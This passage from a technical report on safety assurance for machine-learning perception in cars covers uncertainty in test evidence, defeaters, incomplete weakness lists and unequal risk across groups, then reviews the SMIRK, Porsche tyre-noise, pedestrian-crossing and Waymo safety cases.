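The last column treats each opinion as a beta distribution, the usual way to turn an opinion into a range of pass rates. The formula for *u* gives an uncertainty of 0.015 after about 131 fully trusted tests, so a small doubt about quality has cancelled nearly all the benefit of running 40,000 tests. Another 40,000 tests with the same labels and doubts would change almost nothing, because the uncertainty cannot fall below 1.5%. Checking the labels or collecting images from other roads would help much more.

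The exact percentages are less reliable than this conclusion. With a base rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the expected pass rate after the discount would be 99.36%. The two levels of trust are also judgements, and Burton and Herd acknowledge that all methods of this kind depend on such judgements. Herd and Burton found in their experiments that single figures tend to overestimate a model's performance, which is a good reason to report a range even if its limits are approximate.

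### Counter-arguments inside the case

People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may overlook evidence against it. One remedy is to include objections, which safety engineers call defeaters, in the case. For the claim that the detector finds stop signs on British roads, a defeater might be that it learned to rely on signs being on the right. The team could answer this by testing the detector on signs on the left. If it fails these tests, the team has to retrain it or narrow the claim.

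In one approach, confidence depends on how many of the known defeaters the team has eliminated. A team that scores nine out of ten may have eliminated only trivial defeaters and left a serious one, such as the car being unable to detect wheelchairs. A team can also raise its score by listing more defeaters that are easy to eliminate.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is stricter. Each step of the argument needs a stated reason why the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one. The team looks for defeaters until it is confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision to release the system, and it records the doubts it accepts. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* applies the method to cars.

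Assurance 2.0 also involves judging how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of a detector's heat maps would highlight the sign if it had learned to recognise signs, and 90% would if it relied partly on the signs' position. One map that highlights the sign then multiplies the odds of the first explanation over the second by only 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. If the detector would have a 95% chance of passing a test on left-hand signs under the first explanation and a 20% chance under the second, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75. A large amount of evidence can therefore carry little weight if it would be almost as likely were the claim false.

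*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites several attempts to generate safety cases or defeaters with large language models. Generating objections seems the safer use, because a bad objection wastes some of an engineer's time, whereas a fluent but wrong argument could persuade an assessor. Even a long list of generated defeaters may still omit an important one.

### No list of weaknesses is complete

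An assurance argument based on known weaknesses can be challenged on the grounds that nobody can show the list of weaknesses is complete. For example, a developer who has dealt with all fourteen safety concerns listed by Abrecht and colleagues has not shown that no others exist.

Direct measurement partly answers this objection. A missed sign counts as a failure in a test drive whether or not anyone has listed its cause, so a low measured failure rate means that unlisted weaknesses together cause few failures under the test conditions. The list can therefore be incomplete if the remaining weaknesses are rare enough.

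The developer can estimate how rare the unseen kinds of failure are. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, gives the rough probability that the next observation is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If a team tests 100,000 approaches and finds five kinds of failure that each occurred once, about one approach in 20,000 should produce a kind of failure not yet seen. That rate may be acceptable for a driver-assistance function but not for a driverless car. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles the tests, so it does not account for new kinds of vehicle or road sign.

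### Evidence that does not add up to the claim

In Cheng and colleagues' example of the enlarged pedestrian boxes, more evidence for the two stated claims could not have made up for the missing claim. A developer using Burton's categories could overlook such a gap and collect evidence until there seemed to be enough.

Translating an argument into formal logic, as they did, is worthwhile for the main steps, but it does not show that the claims are true. A team can easily write "The training data faithfully represent the ODD" as a premise, but it still has to support that premise with evidence, which is never conclusive.

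Making an argument logically complete can also lower the justified confidence in it, because the conclusion depends on more claims. If the argument needs ten claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the probability that all ten are true is about 60% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. More evidence for one claim does not make up for doubt about another. A claim can be false without much effect on safety, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that the car has a 40% chance of being unsafe.

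### Low average risk and high risk for some people

Koopman and Widen object that a low average risk may hide an unacceptable risk to some people. Suppose human drivers cause ten deaths per billion miles, eight in cars and two among pedestrians, while automated cars cause seven, three in cars and four among pedestrians. The automated cars would save lives overall but double the number of pedestrians killed.

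The probabilistic safety contract has the same problem. If wheelchair users appear in one pedestrian encounter out of 1,000, a detector that misses all of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Label errors can make this worse. Burton and Herd warn that such errors may affect some classes of input more than others, in which case the tests would understate the risk to those groups.

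A developer can respond by setting a separate limit for each group, but this requires a great deal of testing. If the car may miss at most 0.5% of wheelchair users, all 598 trials without a miss from the earlier calculation must be encounters with wheelchair users. Collecting them in ordinary driving would take about 598,000 encounters with pedestrians. Staged tests are quicker, but the team then has to argue that they resemble real encounters.

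Separate limits do not settle which groups to protect or how much extra risk to one group is acceptable to benefit others. Burton and Herd say such conflicts between people's interests are one source of specification insufficiencies. More engineering evidence can show how the risk is distributed, but regulators or the public have to decide which distribution is fair.

### Whether complex networks can be assured at all

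Some engineers doubt that anyone can make a convincing safety argument for a complex neural network. Ladkin considers it an open question how to verify and validate machine learning in safety-critical systems. The methods in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety from which ISO 26262 derives, do not handle black-box software. Statistical evaluation could in principle replace them, but Ladkin notes that its use for safety-related software is controversial.

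Burton and Herd also report continuing debate about whether such an argument is possible for functions like camera-based obstacle detection. Burton's team made a convincing case for a simple function by choosing a simple model whose properties it could determine with high certainty, as in the tyre-noise example discussed in the next section. That result does not carry over to a network with hundreds of millions of parameters.

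The answer depends partly on how low a failure rate the developer has to demonstrate. The earlier calculations showed that a developer can test whether a detector misses fewer than one sign in 200, but not whether a network fails less than once in 100 million hours. The first claim may be enough if other parts of the car can compensate for most of the network's errors, but the doubters have the stronger case if the car depends on the network alone.

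Burton and Herd therefore propose that developers restrict the conditions of use until the remaining doubts are acceptable, and relax the restrictions as evidence from the road accumulates. If the evidence gets worse, developers should restrict or withdraw the function. They also allow developers to renegotiate the network's requirements, for example by adding a redundant sensor so that the network is permitted to miss more. The policy is sensible but can conflict with commercial interests, since a function that works only on dry motorways by day is harder to sell.

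Burton sees another obstacle in how researchers divide the work. Safety engineers have described argument structures but not given detailed criteria for the evidence, while machine-learning researchers have improved individual measures without showing that these measures make a system acceptably safe. Until studies connect the measures to failures on the road, assessors have little basis for deciding whether a robustness score of 0.9 is good enough.

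Large language models in cars add new difficulties. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a GSN argument with two controls for delayed steering, a hazard that can arise if a model takes too long to answer. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment (making a model act in accordance with human values).

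It also separates upstream assurance, which concerns the model provider, from downstream assurance in the vehicle. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose language model may have no access to its training data. Without that access, the carmaker cannot check the data for goal G3 and has to rely on its own tests, controls elsewhere in the car and information from the provider.

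## Assurance cases that have been built and published

Few developers have published a safety case for a neural network together with its evidence. The most complete one covers SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and exists only in a simulator. Porsche and a research institute have described a case for a function in real cars, but it relies on a model far simpler than a neural network. Outsiders can read about a robotaxi developer's method and crash record, but not the full safety argument.

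### SMIRK and its top claim

A Swedish team from the research institute RISE and several companies built SMIRK to demonstrate a complete safety case with open code. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes how a radar first finds any object that the car would hit within 4 seconds. A YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a "safety cage" compares the object with the training data. The car brakes at full force only if the object is similar enough to that data.

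The top claim is that the component that recognises pedestrians satisfies its safety requirements within the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is tiny, covering only single-lane country roads between open fields, on clear days with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed.

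The requirements cover only upright people, so the claim does not extend to wheelchair users or people who have fallen in the road. It also excludes deliberate attacks. The team stresses that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The claim also depends on the requirements being right, and some of their numbers have a weak basis. The team took the main one, an accuracy of 93%, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in simulation that it worked, but did not derive it from a permitted rate of injuries. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* identifies the same gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that someone has already broken the vehicle's risk limit down into targets for the AI component. Paterson and colleagues list defining precise metrics for such requirements as an open question.

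### How SMIRK handles generalisation

The simulator has eight human figures. The team trained the network on three, used two for internal tests and kept three for verification. Splitting the data by figure gives a better test than splitting the images at random, because the network has to detect figures that were not in its training data. Engineers who had not worked on the network ran the verification tests.

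The surroundings hardly change, however. Apart from moving clouds, the scenes contain only what the team's scripts put there. The objects that the network must not mistake for pedestrians are a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder. The results therefore don't show whether the network would mistake dogs, litter bins or shadows for pedestrians, and the team names this as a main limitation of simulated data.

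The verification data contain 208,884 images. The table compares four requirements, as the specification states them, with the results.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
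| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

About 4% of the images within 80 metres contain no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score about 96% in the first row. The position estimates were also good. The largest error was 12.8 cm, and the limit was 50 cm.

Neither version meets all four limits. The network alone produces too many false detections, which is why the team added the cage. With the cage, too many sequences contain two or more misses. The team nevertheless reports that SMIRK meets every requirement, because it checked the last row against a limit of 3%. The specification requires 99% of sequences to be free of such misses, so the limit is 1%.

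### What the safety cage costs

The cage uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. A large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar object. Within 80 metres, the cage cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972, rejecting nine correct detections for every false one.

The team accepted this trade-off because its hazard analysis found that a driver can usually make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but can do nothing if the car suddenly brakes for no reason. The trade-off would be hard to defend in a driverless car, where nobody would be there to brake.

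The verification images show a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. In the published counts, the road worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses added by the cage. All 2,762 occur within 50 metres. The worker appears in roughly 29,000 images at that distance, so the cage rejects him in about 9% of them. That is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is well below it.

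His clothes are the likely cause, because the three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes. The team did not test this explanation and instead named children as the most difficult group. Children accounted for many more misses overall, but mostly beyond 80 metres, where the requirements do not apply. Koopman and Widen's objection that a low average risk can hide a high risk to some people therefore applies even to a case with only eight simulated figures.

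Two design rules add to the doubt. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, so one wrong rejection before braking starts can prevent braking altogether. SMIRK also switches the cage off within 10 metres, because the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range.

### The braking tests

The team also tested the complete SMIRK system in 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric shape. It started braking for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. The outcomes were the same when the team repeated the tests with speeds and distances changed by up to 10%.

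The car still hit two of the 25 pedestrians. In one run, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the collision. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before hitting her. The gap would close in about a second, but even half a second of hard braking should have slowed the car by several metres per second. The team notes that the car barely slowed down but doesn't explain why.

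Both runs count as passes because the test, like the top-level requirement, only requires SMIRK to start braking. The evidence therefore supports a claim about when the car brakes, but more would be needed to show how many people it would save. The number of runs is also small. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs were a random sample of encounters, passing all 50 would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

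SMIRK's great strength is that anyone can find such problems, because the code, the safety documents and 185 GB of images are public. To publish it, though, the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, because the companies involved were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability. The safety case also took considerable work, with 34 separate items of evidence for one pedestrian on an empty road. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* lists the effort of producing such evidence as a limitation of AMLAS.

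### Porsche's tyre-noise classifier

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues describe a classifier that uses the sound of the tyres, recorded by microphones in the wheel housings, to decide whether the road surface is dry. The car then adapts systems such as the suspension or the spoiler. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, developed the safety case with Porsche.

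In an earlier version, the chassis software limited how far it acted on the classifier's output. A wrong output could do so little harm that ISO 26262 required only ordinary quality management and no safety integrity level. Porsche then considered relaxing those limits to get more benefit from the classifier, which would make its errors more dangerous. The new requirement, rated ASIL B (the second-lowest of the four levels), was that the component must not report "dry" on a road that is not dry.

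The classifier's errors matter for safety only when it reports "dry" on a road that is not dry. If it reports "not dry" on a dry road, the car is just more cautious than it needs to be, so the designers could make "not dry" the answer in every doubtful case. The component reports "dry" only after combining several samples from several microphones, and it reports "not dry" if they conflict.

### Too many combinations of tyres and roads

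The engineers built a domain model, a structured list of everything that affects the sound, to find out what could make a wet road sound dry. It divides the tyres, the road surface and the medium through which the sound travels into properties, such as the tyres' rubber mixture, pressure and size. Even for this simple function, there were far too many possible combinations to test. For example, a hypothetical model with twelve properties and five values for each would have 244 million combinations.

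The team used expert knowledge to cut the list. For tyre size, it tested only the smallest and largest. It left out combinations of properties when it found no sign that they had an effect beyond those of the individual properties. In the invented example, testing each of the twelve properties at its two extremes would take only 24 tests.

This reduction is the weakest step in the case. Testing the extremes is enough only if the sizes in between are no worse, and a medium-sized tyre could resonate in a way that neither extreme does. Two properties that are harmless separately could also be dangerous together. The team drove on test tracks and public roads to look for results that the domain model could not explain, and refined the model when they found any. Burton and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how detailed such a model has to be or how much testing is enough.

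### What the simpler model gained over a neural network

The classifier uses a method called adaptive generalised learning vector quantisation. Training produces a prototype for each class, which is a typical set of sound features. At run time, the program calculates the distance between a new sample and the "dry" prototype:

report "dry" if ‖x − p‖ < θ

Here x is the new sample, p is the prototype, and θ is a threshold. The program also shifts p according to the driving situation, using a polynomial that engineers can read.

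The classifier's prototype allowed checks for the safety case that a deep neural network would not have allowed. Experts could judge whether the prototype resembled the sound of a dry road, and they could look for likely errors in the region around it that the classifier labels "dry".

The formula also limits the effect of small disturbances. If θ is 1 and a sample from a wet road lies at a distance of 1.5 from the prototype, a disturbance that moves the sample by less than 0.5 cannot change the answer to "dry". This follows from the geometry and doesn't require the case-by-case proofs needed to verify a neural network. The guarantee applies only to the extracted features and a fixed prototype, so the engineers still have to check how noise in the recording affects the features and how the polynomial moves the prototype.

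Because the output changes smoothly, the engineers could also study one factor at a time, such as tyre tread depth, and run far fewer field tests. With a neural network, good results for new and worn tyres would be weaker evidence of good performance on tyres in between.

However, the method generalised poorly, because a single prototype cannot represent every dry road, and it did not handle completely new types of surface. In some situations the polynomial moved the "dry" prototype towards the sounds of non-dry roads, which made the dangerous error more likely. The team proposed adding uncertainty estimates and a detector of unfamiliar sounds.

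Burton and colleagues compare the properties of the two kinds of model but do not report how a neural network performed on the same recordings. They also give no error rate, number of test kilometres or numerical target for false "dry" reports. Readers can follow the argument but cannot check whether the evidence is strong enough, and the team recommends an assessment by a qualified third party.

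The method would also be of little use for finding pedestrians. One prototype works reasonably well for dry roads because they sound similar, but no single prototype image would resemble a running child, a man with a pram and a woman half hidden by a van.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) deals with a harder task than either of these. The network has to find every pedestrian at a crossing in images from a camera behind the windscreen. The top requirement is that the car stops if a pedestrian is crossing. The operational design domain covers British roads in daylight and varying weather.

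The researchers, from Bosch and the University of York, require the network to find pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. They reason that comfortable braking slows a car by about 20 km/h per second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. But at that rate the car stops in 3 seconds, after 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in that time if it did not brake.

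The mistake is on the safe side, but the margin depends on how hard the car brakes. At the gentler 3 m/s² used in earlier examples, the car needs 46 metres to stop, which leaves the system only about a quarter of a second to react. Readers can work this out because the reasoning is published along with the requirement.

They address generalisation mainly through requirements on the data. The images must include a "sufficient" range of weather, pedestrians, distances and partly hidden people, but this can't be tested unless "sufficient" is defined. The SMIRK team noticed the problem when it reused the requirements, and asked for the complete range instead. A complete range is possible in a simulator, which has a finite catalogue of people and conditions, but not on a British street.

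Another requirement is that the network must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame out of five, because the tracking software can ignore a single missed frame. Even one sequence with more misses would violate this requirement. SMIRK's version only has to hold in 99% of sequences, so it is easier to test.

Gauerhof and colleagues evaluate the requirements on JAAD, a public dataset of road scenes with pedestrians. They concentrate on the data and the training, so their study covers a substantial part of a safety case but not all of it. They leave out unnecessary stops and assume that people cross only at the crossing. In the Tempe crash, the pedestrian was crossing elsewhere. The assumption is harmless in a worked example, but a developer would have to replace it before reusing the argument.

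KI-Absicherung, a German project with 28 partners, aimed to make the safety of AI in cars verifiable, with pedestrian detection as its main example, according to Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*. Feifel's dissertation, defended in December 2025, proposes a method for building a safety argument for camera-based pedestrian detection. Outside the car industry, *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) draws lessons from a driverless regional train, where a neural network has to detect obstacles on the track.

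### What Waymo publishes

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, so their safety case has to cover far more than these examples. *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) introduces Waymo's approach to writing that case. Waymo states its claims in tables, using ordinary language, and follows the same structure for each of its safety methods, such as collision avoidance testing. An outsider can see from this how Waymo organises its argument, but to judge it, an assessor would also need the acceptance limits, the test results and the doubts that Waymo decided to accept.

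In December 2025, Waymo also described how its system combines fast and slow AI models to predict what other road users will do, and called the resulting decisions "demonstrably safe". *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) links the disclosure to public concern after several incidents in which animals died. The description helps outsiders ask better questions, but it does not show how often the predictions are wrong.

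The crash record is much stronger evidence. Harvey (2025), in *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, reports a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles driven without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers. The comparison depends on an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same roads. Even if that estimate were double the true rate, Waymo's cars would still have had 70% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

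Outsiders can check part of this. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a set of online research notes by kvynlim, reports that Waymo has offered crash data for download since September 2024, and that by September 2025 the data covered 127 million miles. That is still too few miles to establish whether the cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. If human drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles, a car with the same rate would have a 28% chance of covering 127 million miles without one.

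Crash statistics also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus. Waymo's school-bus citations revealed a specific fault that the fleet's low average injury rate did not show.

### The audit of Waymo's safety case

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited Waymo's safety case and remote assistance programmes. The audits took several months, and Waymo says it is the first autonomous driving company to complete both. Waymo (2024) had announced an earlier TÜV SÜD review, which covered only Waymo's work with police, fire and other emergency services.

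EVMagz reports that TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's safety case programme examined how the company develops and maintains its safety case, including its policy documents, management and day-to-day practice. Such an audit can establish that Waymo reviews its claims, records its decisions and updates the case when the software changes. To check whether a particular claim is true, such as one about how often a network misses pedestrians in heavy rain, an auditor would also need to examine the test data and ideally repeat some of the tests.

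After an inspection lasting several days, TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's remote assistance practices matched the guidelines of the AVSC, an industry consortium. The remote agent's mistake about the school bus in Austin came two months after TÜV SÜD's finding was announced. One mistake does not prove that the audit was careless, because people make mistakes even in well-run organisations. But a safety argument that relies on remote agents needs their error rate, and following good practice does not establish that rate.

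Regulators also receive other documents, some of them public. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo asked for approval of a new passenger safety plan dated January 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved a larger ODD in November 2025, which included San Diego and Sacramento and allowed Waymo to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. Outsiders can learn from the filing where Waymo may operate, but the passenger safety plan is separate from the safety case.

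BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by contrast, provides formulas that outsiders can check and reuse. However, its example numbers are simplified, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation that BMW relied on for its own cars.

### The cases compared

| Case | Task | Model | ODD | Evidence | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Recognise one pedestrian and start braking | Opaque: two neural networks | Simulated country roads on clear days | Public code, data and test counts | Whether anything carries over to real roads, and why the cage rejects the road worker |
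| Tyre noise | Tell dry roads from others | Readable prototypes | Many tyres, surfaces and driving situations | Expert inspection, simulation and field tests, without published error rates | Whether the domain model is complete, and how rare a false "dry" must be |
| Pedestrian crossing | Find every pedestrian at a crossing | Opaque: a neural network | British roads in daylight | Reasoned requirements, and an evaluation on public images | Whether the data are sufficient, and what happens after training |
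| Waymo | Drive without a human | Opaque: several AI models in a larger system | Large parts of several US cities, day and night | Crash data and an audit of the process | Whether the unpublished claims and limits are sound |

The cases also differ in the consequences of a cautious response, which affect the argument as much as the model does. The tyre-noise classifier can report "not dry" whenever it is unsure, and the car loses only a little performance. SMIRK's cautious response is not to brake, which is acceptable only while an attentive driver can brake instead. A robotaxi has no response that is always safe, because stopping in traffic can also cause a collision.

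If Porsche replaced the prototypes with a neural network, it could keep "not dry" as the answer in doubtful cases. The safety case would lose the expert inspection of the prototypes and the distance-based guarantee, so it would need many more tests. It would also need a reliable way of detecting when the network's output was uncertain, which SMIRK's cage shows can be hard even on an empty road.
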